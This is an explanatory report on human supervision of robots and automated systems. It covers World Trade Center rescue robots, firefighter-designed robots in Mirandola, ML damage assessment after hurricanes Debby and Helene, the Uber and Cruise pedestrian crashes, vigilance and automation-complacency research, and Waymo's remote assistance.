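Rescuers called the robots out on eight shifts but used them on only four, to look into eight voids in the rubble. The smallest robots were the size of a shoebox. They went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, whereas a camera on a pole reached about 2 metres. The robots found several sets of remains but no survivors. Runs inside a void averaged less than seven minutes, and on one 12-hour shift the team searched for 13 minutes and spent most of the rest waiting.

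Operators drove every robot by hand, and each robot needed two people. One steered from a control unit while the other held the robot's cable or safety rope. The second person pulled the line about once a minute to keep it from tangling, and about nine times per run used it to help the robot over obstacles or deeper into the rubble. The fan-out was half a robot per person, the same as for the two-person bridge drone, although the drone's second person worked with a screen instead of a rope.

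On one shift, information from people on site quickly reached the robot team and changed its plan. A crane operator had opened three tunnels, one of which seemed to connect to the subway and a food court. The cranes would start again in 20 minutes, and getting permission for a person to crawl in would have taken longer. The team therefore chose the Solem, a larger robot that was faster than the others and more likely to get over irregular rubble.

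The Solem lost its radio link seven minutes into the run, on its way back. Its safety rope broke when the team tried to pull it out, and nobody recovered it. Every step up to the choice of robot had worked, but only a person could drive the Solem, so it was stranded once the connection failed, as Quince was at Fukushima ten years later.

At the end of each shift, rescue teams also briefed the next team about the area, and the incoming team then asked for the robots it thought most suitable. This simple routine helped preserve the knowledge most likely to be lost when shifts change.

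### What the operators missed

The operators had a poor view. The camera was blocked for an average of 18% of each run, often by the loose paper that filled the voids. The picture gave no sense of depth and did not show what was to either side, so robots got stuck against obstacles just out of sight. Experienced operators spent about 10% of the time adjusting the headlights, although they knew that the camera compensated automatically and cancelled the effect. They told the researchers they were trying anything that might improve their view. For another 9% of the time, the robot was stuck on top of a piece of rubble or had its tracks in the wrong position.

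Other early studies found the same weakness. In *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control*, Bruemmer, Few and colleagues (2005) note that operators at the World Trade Center, in a rescue training exercise and at a robot competition all had trouble navigating because they could not tell where the robot was or what it was facing.

The most serious errors were missed remains. One picture from inside a hollow steel beam showed a torso, a head and a hand. Many rescuers looked at it repeatedly on site and identified only the torso. Firefighters in Tampa, Florida, noticed the head and hand when they reviewed the tapes later. Murphy concludes that unaided human perception may not be good enough for search and rescue, especially when people are exhausted.

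Nobody knows how many other remains the teams missed, because nobody knows what was in the voids. The comparison also favours the reviewers in Tampa, who were not standing on a burning rubble pile and could take their time. But it shows that people on site can still misread an image. Distance did not put the reviewers at a disadvantage here, because the information they needed was in the image and did not depend on anyone's memory of the place.

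Murphy is also known for finding that people contributed to more than half of robot failures. The World Trade Center data cannot confirm this figure, because they record how often and for how long operators made errors but do not sort the robots' failures by cause. Several of the breakdowns in *Trial by Fire* began with equipment. A piece of metal jammed one robot's track, another robot's track came off, probably because the heat had softened it, and the Solem lost its radio link. The percentage also depends on what counts as a contribution. For example, the Solem was lost because a radio failed and a rope broke, but people were pulling on the rope when it broke.

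*Human-Robot Interactions in Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Casper, 2002) suggests that errors in controlling a robot are more common than errors in deciding where to use it. If so, people on site were already fairly good at deciding where to use the robot, which depended on their own knowledge, and needed more help with driving it.

### Whether a second person at the screen helps

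Several rescuers looked but did not find the head and the hand in the steel beam. Like the bridge inspectors at Purdue, they tended to miss the same things as one another, so a second person may help more by taking on part of the work than by repeating the same search.

A simulator experiment on remotely driven sensor vehicles offers some support for this. Eight pairs of operators finished their missions sooner than eight people working alone, even though the pairs had to spend time talking to each other. The pairs also rated the system as more usable. With so few teams, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

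In a field exercise with rescue robots, operators who understood the scene better also talked more with their teammates about how to search. Talking may have improved their understanding, or their better understanding may have given them more to say. Only 16% of what the operators said concerned the state of the surroundings or connected what they saw with something they already knew. The robots stood still for about half the time. Operators spent much of their effort working out what was on the screen, which left little for considering the stairwells and neighbours' reports that might have told them where to look.

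### Firefighters in the design team

NIFTi, a research project that the European Union funded from 2010 to 2013, tried to bring in rescuers' knowledge earlier. The fire brigade of Dortmund in Germany and Italy's national fire corps were partners. They helped write the requirements, took part in yearly exercises and told the engineers what was wrong with the results, according to *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response* (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014).

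In the first trial, in January 2011, firefighters drove robots through a mock tunnel accident in Dortmund. Three of them tried the project's main robot on a 15-minute task, and technical trouble forced two to stop early. The local fire chief told a newspaper that such robots would play no role in disaster response, at least in the chief's lifetime. After a second exercise that summer, with a better robot and a larger team, the chief expected a first deployment in the foreseeable future.

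The trials also taught the engineers how firefighters search. Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues report in *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue* that firefighters at an accident move between vantage points, such as a spot where they can see into a car. The firefighters drove the robots the same way, so the engineers built this behavior into the software. When an operator orders the robot to "go to the car", the software works out where the windows are and sends the robot to a place where it can look through one.

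Designers can put this knowledge into the software before any disaster because it is professional knowledge that applies across sites. People still have to pass site-specific information, such as the whereabouts of a man who slept in the basement, through the chain on the day.

In the second exercise, the researchers listened to team members talk and found that nearly every message referred to a place, such as a victim "under the shelves in the room at the end of corridor, right". To record such messages, an interface needs a map that people can write on. Bruemmer and colleagues had built one that let both the robot and the operator add labels, and let the operator lay still pictures over the matching part of the map. They found that operators who used the map instead of live video had less work and made fewer driving errors. However, their volunteers were novices looking for objects in an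 indoor arena, and the operator chose labels from a menu. A menu written in advance may well have no label for a wall that moved overnight, even if it has one for an obstacle.

NIFTi's researchers also found that communication can break down at the operator when the operator doesn't trust the robot. When operators were unsure what a robot was doing, why it was doing it or whether it had registered the task as complete, they went back to driving it by hand, regardless of what it could do on its own. An operator who is busy steering has less attention for messages from the scene.

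### Two churches in Mirandola

In May 2012, two major earthquakes struck the Emilia-Romagna region of northern Italy. The Italian fire corps asked the NIFTi project to help assess damage to historic buildings. Its team worked in the closed zone of Mirandola from 24 to 27 July, using a tracked ground robot and small drones in a church and a cathedral.

Five roles supported one ground robot and one drone: an operator and a "mission specialist" for each machine, and a commander. Both operators were still overloaded. The ground robot's operator could relax a little when the robot stopped to look at something, but the drone needed its operator's constant attention while it was in the air. The days were long, and the temperature reached 35 to 40 °C.

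Firefighters and researchers chose the targets together. After the first flights, they agreed on names for landmarks, such as "column 4", so that everyone could refer to the same place. Agreeing on names took almost no effort and strengthened the second and third links in the chain.

Other information got lost between missions because the system had no good way of storing what people learned from one flight for the next crew. The drone's video of the church of San Francesco suggested that the ground robot could reach the top of the nave from the western aisle, but when the robot got there, the ground was impassable. The robot still took some video of the altar, but the team had to plan another flight to get the view it wanted. The researchers wished the operator could have called up the drone's earlier video of wherever the robot was. Their software could pin annotated snapshots to a map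 after a mission, but it could not show old video during a new one.

Kruijff and colleagues report that local rescue workers were sceptical at first but fully adopted the robots once they realised what information they could get from them. This is the developers' own account, and nobody compared the results with those of a team without firefighters. Still, rescuers asked for the robots and helped to direct them during the four days, which is more than most research projects achieve. Involving users early did not remove the overload or the gaps between missions.

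### Drones with a person on the loop

A drone that flies itself would have spared the operator in Mirandola much of this work. Jane Cleland-Huang, a software engineer at the University of Notre Dame, and her colleagues design emergency systems in which several drones search a river or watch a fire by themselves while a person on the loop supervises them. For each kind of mission, they specify beforehand which decisions the drones make alone, which roles people have, and where people and drones need to exchange information.

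The supervisor needs to know what each drone is doing and why. If one leaves its search area, the supervisor must be able to tell whether it has detected something, is running out of battery or has made a mistake. But Ankit Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's 2021 paper on explaining the decisions of drone swarms starts from the premise that detailed explanations from many drones can overload people and leave them with a worse understanding of the situation. Designers therefore have to decide which events justify interrupting the supervisor with an explanation. Sighting a possible victim clearly does, but a routine change of altitude probably does not.

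Responders also need to be able to send information to the drones, because they have knowledge of the job and the place that the software lacks. If a witness has seen a swimmer further downstream, the supervisor needs a quick way to move the search there. Without one, the supervisor would have to steer one drone by hand and leave the others unwatched, which the CSIRO operators disliked about the joystick.

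### Damage labels after hurricanes Debby and Helene

After a hurricane, drones usually bring back far more pictures than anyone can look at. At recent disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day. In August and September 2024, after hurricanes Debby and Helene, researchers from Texas A&M University used machine learning to assess damage in such pictures, apparently the first such use in a real disaster response. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the system. Murphy, the roboticist who worked at the World Trade Center, helped develop it.

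A drone team from Florida State University photographed an area, and mapping software stitched the pictures into one large image. The model then took the outline of each building from an existing map and gave the building a damage label, such as "no damage" or "destroyed". It processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes.

The researchers had tested the model on 4,092 buildings from four earlier disasters that it had not encountered in training. They scored it with a measure called macro F1. For each of the five damage categories, precision is the share of buildings with that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of buildings deserving the label that receive it. The two combine as:

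*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. This model scored 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. It was useful for roughly sorting buildings, but not good enough for anyone to act on a single label without checking it.

### Who checked the labels

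Members of the research team ran the model remotely and inspected all of its output before passing it to emergency managers. This made them humans in the loop for delivering labels, and their inspection caught at least one serious error.

*Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes how poor connections at Dekle Beach, Florida, after Helene led the drone team to shrink an image before sending it. Each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 centimetres in the image from the nearby town of Mayo, where individual roof tiles were visible. The researchers judged the model's labels from the shrunken image to be invalid and withheld them. When the full image arrived, after the drone teams had gone home, the model gave a different label to 82.6% of the buildings. The total of 415 buildings assessed includes those at Dekle Beach,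 so not every assessment reached an emergency manager.

The outlines on the map also did not line up with the buildings in the picture, so the model was partly labelling lawns and roads. The researchers made 13 adjustments by hand to correct 46 outlines at Dekle Beach. Running the model on the full image with and without the corrections produced different labels for 39.1% of the buildings. Someone who can recognise a misplaced outline can fix it, but each correction delays the result.

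An expert could find these errors by looking at a screen, but the check was much less suited to finding damage that the image did not show. Water can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof intact, which the residents would know at once. The model took only an image and a set of outlines as input, so it could not have used a resident's report even if one had reached the researchers. The developers list integrating ground-level assessments as future work.

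### When everyone works from the picture

The official standard for assessing building damage is a physical inspection. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, had no access to inspection results, but they compared the labels that people had given to 15,814 buildings from drone and satellite pictures after three hurricanes. The two labels differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed significantly less damage. Both kinds of picture are taken from above and can mislead people about a flooded house, even though drone pictures are sharper.

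After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, agencies assessed buildings from drone pictures instead of visiting them. People mislabelled the damage, and as a result repairable houses were demolished at great cost to the owners and the agencies, according to a 2024 National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite. The agencies decided not to use virtual inspections again. People made each judgement without a machine-learning model, so a human was in the loop throughout, but no inspector checked the damage in person.

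A second look at the same picture helps up to a point. School students made most of the labels used to train the hurricane model. According to *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), which describes the data, one reviewer checked each label and then a committee checked it again. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) found that the committee changed 6.9% of the labels from drone pictures and 20.9% of those from satellite pictures after the single reviewer had finished.

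Others therefore find much to change in the work of a single approver, and more when the picture is poor. The committee's changes are not a true error rate, though. Its members had the same pictures and nobody visited the buildings, so they could agree and still be wrong about the damage.

### What local teams did with the output

The model's 18 minutes of computing were a small part of the delay. In every case, the researchers could not start work until about a day after the flight ended, mainly because the connections were slow and the drone teams had more urgent uses for them. After one flight during Helene, someone carried the image to the emergency managers by hand, and the model could not run on it until the drone teams had left. Manzini and colleagues recommend sending computers into the field with the drones, which would remove most of this delay.

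The researchers also had trouble getting the results back to the emergency operations centre. After Debby, they delivered maps in formats that need specialist software, and the centre's only mapping specialist was soon overloaded. For Helene, they followed the managers' advice and added plain tables and PDF files with street addresses, so that anyone with an ordinary computer could look up a house.

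We do not know what the managers decided based on the labels. The developers acknowledge that they have not yet measured the system's effect on the response, so there is no evidence that it got help to anyone sooner. Burke, Murphy and colleagues had argued years earlier, in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction*, that researchers should judge rescue robots by their effect on the whole system of work. By that standard, even an accurate label has little value if it reaches a manager a day late in an unreadable file.

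Practitioners seem to take the same view. The researchers trained 91 people from 57 agencies to use the system, and only one of their questions was about how well the model had scored. They mostly wanted to know whether the output would fit into their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

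This lack of interest in accuracy is understandable in people who are short of time, but it is risky. If local staff don't ask how often the labels are wrong, only the researchers are checking them. Manzini and colleagues consider this unsustainable because the researchers may not be available for the next storm. Local staff who can send someone to a doubtful address are best placed to take over the checking. They would need to know which addresses are doubtful, and the developers want future models to flag likely errors.

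### The case for central teams

Local crews have advantages, but they are often tired, hot and short of specialists. The World Trade Center teams worked 12-hour shifts next to a burning pile. A fresh crew in another city, watching the same video live, might have found the head and the hand during the search. The reviewers in Tampa are only one example, and a live crew would have had less time than they did. Organisers could still test the idea cheaply in an exercise, using mannequins whose positions they know.

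Specialist skill is also easier to provide centrally. Few counties employ anyone who would recognise that a model's labels are invalid because the image is too coarse, and no county needs such a person every week, so a shared team can serve many counties. The Texas researchers found misplaced building outlines in pictures from both Florida and Pennsylvania. A local team that saw the problem only once might have blamed a bad map.

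Someone who can compare several damaged towns is also better placed to decide where the next drone should fly than someone standing in one of them. MARBLE's supervisor had the same advantage on a smaller scale when comparing the robots' maps in the tunnels.

A central team can still use local knowledge. In Mirandola, the firefighters met with the robot crew between missions and agreed on what to look at next. A distant team could do much the same by telephone if one person on site had the job of collecting what people know and passing it on. That person's time is valuable in an emergency, which is probably why so often nobody is given the job.

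## Two road crashes in which the supervisor did not act in time

Driverless-car companies have placed supervisors both in the driver's seat and in distant control centres. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel, whose main job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had time to prevent the crash but was not looking. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Its remote staff, more than 1,000 kilometres away in Arizona, connected only after the dragging had started.

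### What the Uber car detected

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 mph (72 km/h) under the control of Uber's software. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

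| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar, about 107 m ahead, and labelled her a vehicle | Had just looked down towards a phone |
| 5.2 | Relabelled her an unknown object that was standing still | Looked down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Looked down |
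| 1.5 | Labelled her "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle directly in the car's path and began a one-second delay | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the steering wheel turned | Began steering left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

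The sensors had tracked her throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and operators encountered them routinely.

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited a second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the operator when this delay began. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently,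 even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it needed:

*braking = speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²*

Police tests found that the car could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road. Braking that hard might just have prevented the collision if the brakes had responded instantly, but Uber had limited the software to 7 m/s².

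The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. With Volvo's system off, Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the operator.

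### Where the operator was looking

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone for the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was, for 34% of the driving time. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times. In an interview, the operator said the car's tablet had been the distraction, but the tablet had recorded no interaction around that time.

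The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The operator in fact looked up about one second before impact and took most of that second to begin steering. No radio link added latency, so the operator spent nearly all of that time seeing the problem and reacting to it.

A person in the car could also see more than its cameras recorded. In the forward-facing video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly down the avenue could make out a colleague in similar clothes from 194 metres away. This was easier because the officer knew whom to look for, but investigators at the scene also found the road much brighter than it looks in the video. A remote supervisor relying on those cameras would probably have had less time to react than the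 operator had.

Uber had recently made the job harder. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cruise was still using two people per test car at the time, according to Fortune (2019).

Supervisors could have discovered the phone use from the recordings made by cameras inside the cars, but they seldom watched them. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. The operator had driven the route 73 times under software control and had received an award for good performance. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times in all, so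 anyone would have expected an uneventful trip.

### What the Cruise car misjudged

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed against the signal and stopped in the road, where a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

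The robotaxi's software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, their predicted paths crossed, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. When she entered the robotaxi's lane, immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the robotaxi sped up slightly. It began braking only just before it hit her.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
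|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software classified the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped |
| 1.83 | It started moving again to pull over |
| By 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip led the software to begin slowing the robotaxi |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

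The software had stopped tracking her as a pedestrian just before impact. It misclassified the crash as a minor side impact and started a manoeuvre designed to bring the car to a safe stop out of traffic. The car was programmed to travel up to 30 metres to find a place to pull over, and it stopped sooner only because her body made a wheel slip. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as a person's.

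### What the remote staff could have done

The robotaxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second between the first stop and the pullover, which was too short for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote staff connected to a car when it had a problem rather than watching each one continuously, so they were out of the loop during ordinary driving.

Five seconds after the impact, the robotaxi had less than four seconds of movement left and was about to slow down anyway. To shorten the dragging, someone would have had to receive the picture, realise that a person was under the robotaxi and get a stop command to it within that time. Even a quick reaction would have spared the woman only the end of the dragging. A message from Cruise's chief operating officer suggests that staff may not have had even that chance. In notes on the Quinn Emanuel investigation, Luu quotes the message as saying that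 the robotaxi moved one or two car lengths before the remote connection. This conflicts with Koopman's timeline on how far it had moved by then, but in both accounts the robotaxi was already moving when staff connected.

Fortune (2024) reports that the Quinn Emanuel investigation, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, could not establish exactly what the remote staff saw. The investigation cites a colleague's notes from interviews with them about a week later. One had seen "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw the robotaxi already pulling over. The investigators learned of these two people only after Cruise had made large layoffs, and neither gave them an interview. Koopman concludes that the remote staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes support a narrower conclusion, that between them the staff knew the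 robotaxi had hit someone and had then moved, but they do not show that anyone had realised the pedestrian was underneath it.

The people running Cruise did not learn about the dragging for hours. A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood leading to the robotaxi and took more than 100 photographs and videos. The contractor followed an instruction to bring the phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the images in the usual chat channel, apparently to protect the woman's privacy. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. Its author had worked out what had happened from the remote centre's data. Later that day, safety engineers asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix, and two senior executives decided against it.

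California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the pullover. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had spoiled several showings. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and closed it after a recall. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. These are good reasons for caution about who knew what, but they matter less for the second-by-second timeline, which comes largely from the robotaxi's own data.

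A person in the driver's seat could have shortened the dragging but probably not prevented it. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. However, someone on board would have needed about a second to react when the robotaxi restarted without warning.

Koopman argues that the robotaxi should not have moved again without at least an override from the remote staff. This would have put a person in the loop for a single decision. The software had detected a collision, though it misclassified the type, so it could have stopped the car and requested approval to move. A remote worker who had just seen someone land on the bonnet would have had enough reason to refuse. But cars would block the road after every minor bump while they waited for an answer, and Cruise was already in dispute with the city over cars that obstructed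 traffic and emergency crews. Even so, blocking the road for a few minutes after a collision seems justified to make sure that nobody is under the car.

### Why people watch automation badly

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth, studying a problem that had troubled wartime radar crews, had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, then levelled off. This decline happens even when people are trying to concentrate and no machine is doing the job for them.

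Automation complacency can also keep a supervisor from acting in time. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered and managed fuel in a flight simulator while an automatic system handled engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine system caught nearly all of them.

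This last result may not apply to the Tempe crash, even though Uber gave its operator little to do besides watch. The laboratory sessions were short and the failures were frequent. Even the more reliable version of the system missed one fault in eight, whereas an Uber operator could go a whole shift without an emergency. The operator in Tempe was also watching a show, which added a second task.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The NTSB drew on this review when it described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, but it also called one of the long looks a deliberate distraction. Both descriptions seem fair. The operator had put the phone in place before setting off, whereas the laboratory volunteers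 were trying to do their job. Still, 50,000 earlier trips on the route would have made watching a show seem less dangerous than it was.

Even people who are paying attention may take over badly if they have not been making the decisions. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated navigation task in which an expert system helped people choose between routes. The help ranged from none to full automation, and the intermediate levels corresponded closely to having a human in the loop and on the loop. When the expert system failed, people who had used full automation took longer to make the next decision than those who had worked without help. They had perceived the information on the screen about as well but understood it less. The researchers attributed this mainly to the change from active to passive processing. Partial automation caused less trouble than full automation,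 which somewhat supports keeping people involved in decisions.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off. As machines did more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once machines went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions. Many robots with a human in the loop already choose actions, so their supervisors are also at risk.

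Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the trade-off in 2020 among licensed operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Those operators were trained professionals doing realistic work in crews, unlike the students in many laboratory studies. The result weakens the case for applying the laboratory findings to every control room, but a lone operator in a test car had much less support than a crew.

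Recent studies of robot operators have focused more on attention and responsibility than on missed failures. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a Swedish master's thesis, Andersson and Othman (2026) had 33 people supervise a simulated ground vehicle with a drone flying ahead of it. People felt significantly more responsible when the vehicle prompted them to take over at difficult points than when it ran without their input, without a corresponding rise in mental workload. When the drone's pictures conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, people were more likely to intervene but did not take significantly longer to decide. The conflicts occurred half the time, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a rare conflict after hours of uneventful watching.

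### Remedies and the evidence for them

After the crash, Uber began using a camera to monitor its operators' eyes, and went back to putting two people in each car. When the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, the camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. This would very probably have caught the operator in Tempe, who looked away for more than three seconds several times in the last few minutes before the crash. The NTSB said that the two changes began to address the problem, but the NTSB had no measurements of their effect.

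Such cameras can miss drivers who watch the road but do not act. In a test-track experiment, Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, until the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, so an eye-tracking camera would have classed them all as attentive. Many had apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

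Tracking attention is harder still when a person supervises several robots, because they can watch the screen steadily but look at the wrong robot. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) recorded people's gaze as they watched two robots through six camera views, then asked them why they had looked from one view to another. Viewing patterns varied between people. The researchers note that eye tracking alone cannot reveal why someone's gaze moved. They hope designers will use such records to make robots less distracting when another robot needs attention, but they have not yet shown that this prevents missed errors.

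The evidence for alerts is stronger. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over an automated car sooner after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none. They were slower if they were holding a device, and faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment, which is practice many supervisors will not have had before a real emergency.

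About 19 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the operator got an alert that the software was disengaging and took control three seconds later. The alert for the crash itself came 0.2 seconds before impact. If it had sounded a second earlier, when the software recognised the emergency, the operator would still have had little time. Volvo's warning system, which was disabled, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which might have been enough for someone who reacted quickly.

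Uber's software recognised the danger too late for an alert to help, and Cruise's software misclassified the crash. Designers can make alerts more sensitive, but Andersson and Othman cite research showing that frequent false alarms can seriously undermine a system.

Shorter shifts address the decline in vigilance. Mackworth found that alternating half-hours of watching and rest largely prevented it. Uber had allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours without a break. After the crash, it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Two hours is still four times as long as Mackworth's half-hour watches. Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented this crash, because the operator was streaming the show from the start of the trip and investigators found no sign of fatigue.

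The effect of adding a second person is uncertain. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television, and could have shouted a warning. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams can also rely too heavily on automated advice, and the second person in Uber's original arrangement spent part of the time on a laptop.

The strongest evidence from Tempe favours emergency braking that does not depend on anyone's attention. When Uber resumed testing, it kept Volvo's emergency braking system switched on, removed the one-second delay and limited its cars to 25 mph (40 km/h). A lower speed gives both the software and the operator more time to react. These measures leave the supervisor with fewer emergencies to catch, but they may also make the supervisor complacent and less ready for those that remain.

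### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. In a 2019 article, she called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

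The outcome of the criminal case in Tempe fits this pattern. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. No court convicted anyone for the one-second delay, the disabled emergency braking or the decision to remove the second person.

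The operator's conduct fits Elish's argument less well. The operator had two to four seconds to act, a real chance to prevent the death, but missed it while watching a show against company rules. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak regulation among the contributing factors. Holding the operator responsible seems reasonable, but holding only the operator criminally responsible is much harder to justify, because Uber had designed a car that relied on constant human attention and had seldom checked whether its operators were attentive.

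In San Francisco, the consequences fell mainly on the company. Cruise lost its permit, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024 it also admitted to filing a false report about the crash with the government and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for doing so.

The car's software began the pullover before the remote staff in Arizona had connected, so no label they applied could have caused the car to start moving. Yet according to the investigation that Cruise published, notes from the company's preparation for its first federal briefing attribute the label "minor collision", and therefore the pullover, to Remote Assistance.

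## Waymo's remote assistance: a wrong answer in Austin and a backlog in San Francisco

Cruise's remote staff connected to a robotaxi only after something had gone wrong. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, remote staff mainly answer questions that the cars send while driving. This process failed in two incidents in the winter of 2025–26. During a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars requested help that replies were delayed and cars stood waiting in the road. Three weeks later, in Austin, Texas, a car sent a question about a school bus, received the wrong answer and drove past the bus while children were boarding.

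### How a car asks for help

Waymo calls the service remote assistance, which means that a distant person gives a robot information or advice while the robot continues to control its own movements. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of road works with cones in an unusual pattern. The car sends a question about which lane the cones close. Before answering, the remote agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, look at a 3D model of what the car has detected, and rewind to see what happened a moment earlier. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path for the car.

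The car stays in control while it waits for the agent to reply, and it usually resolves the question itself first. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) adds that an exchange typically takes seconds and that the agent then returns to a pool to take the next request from any car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

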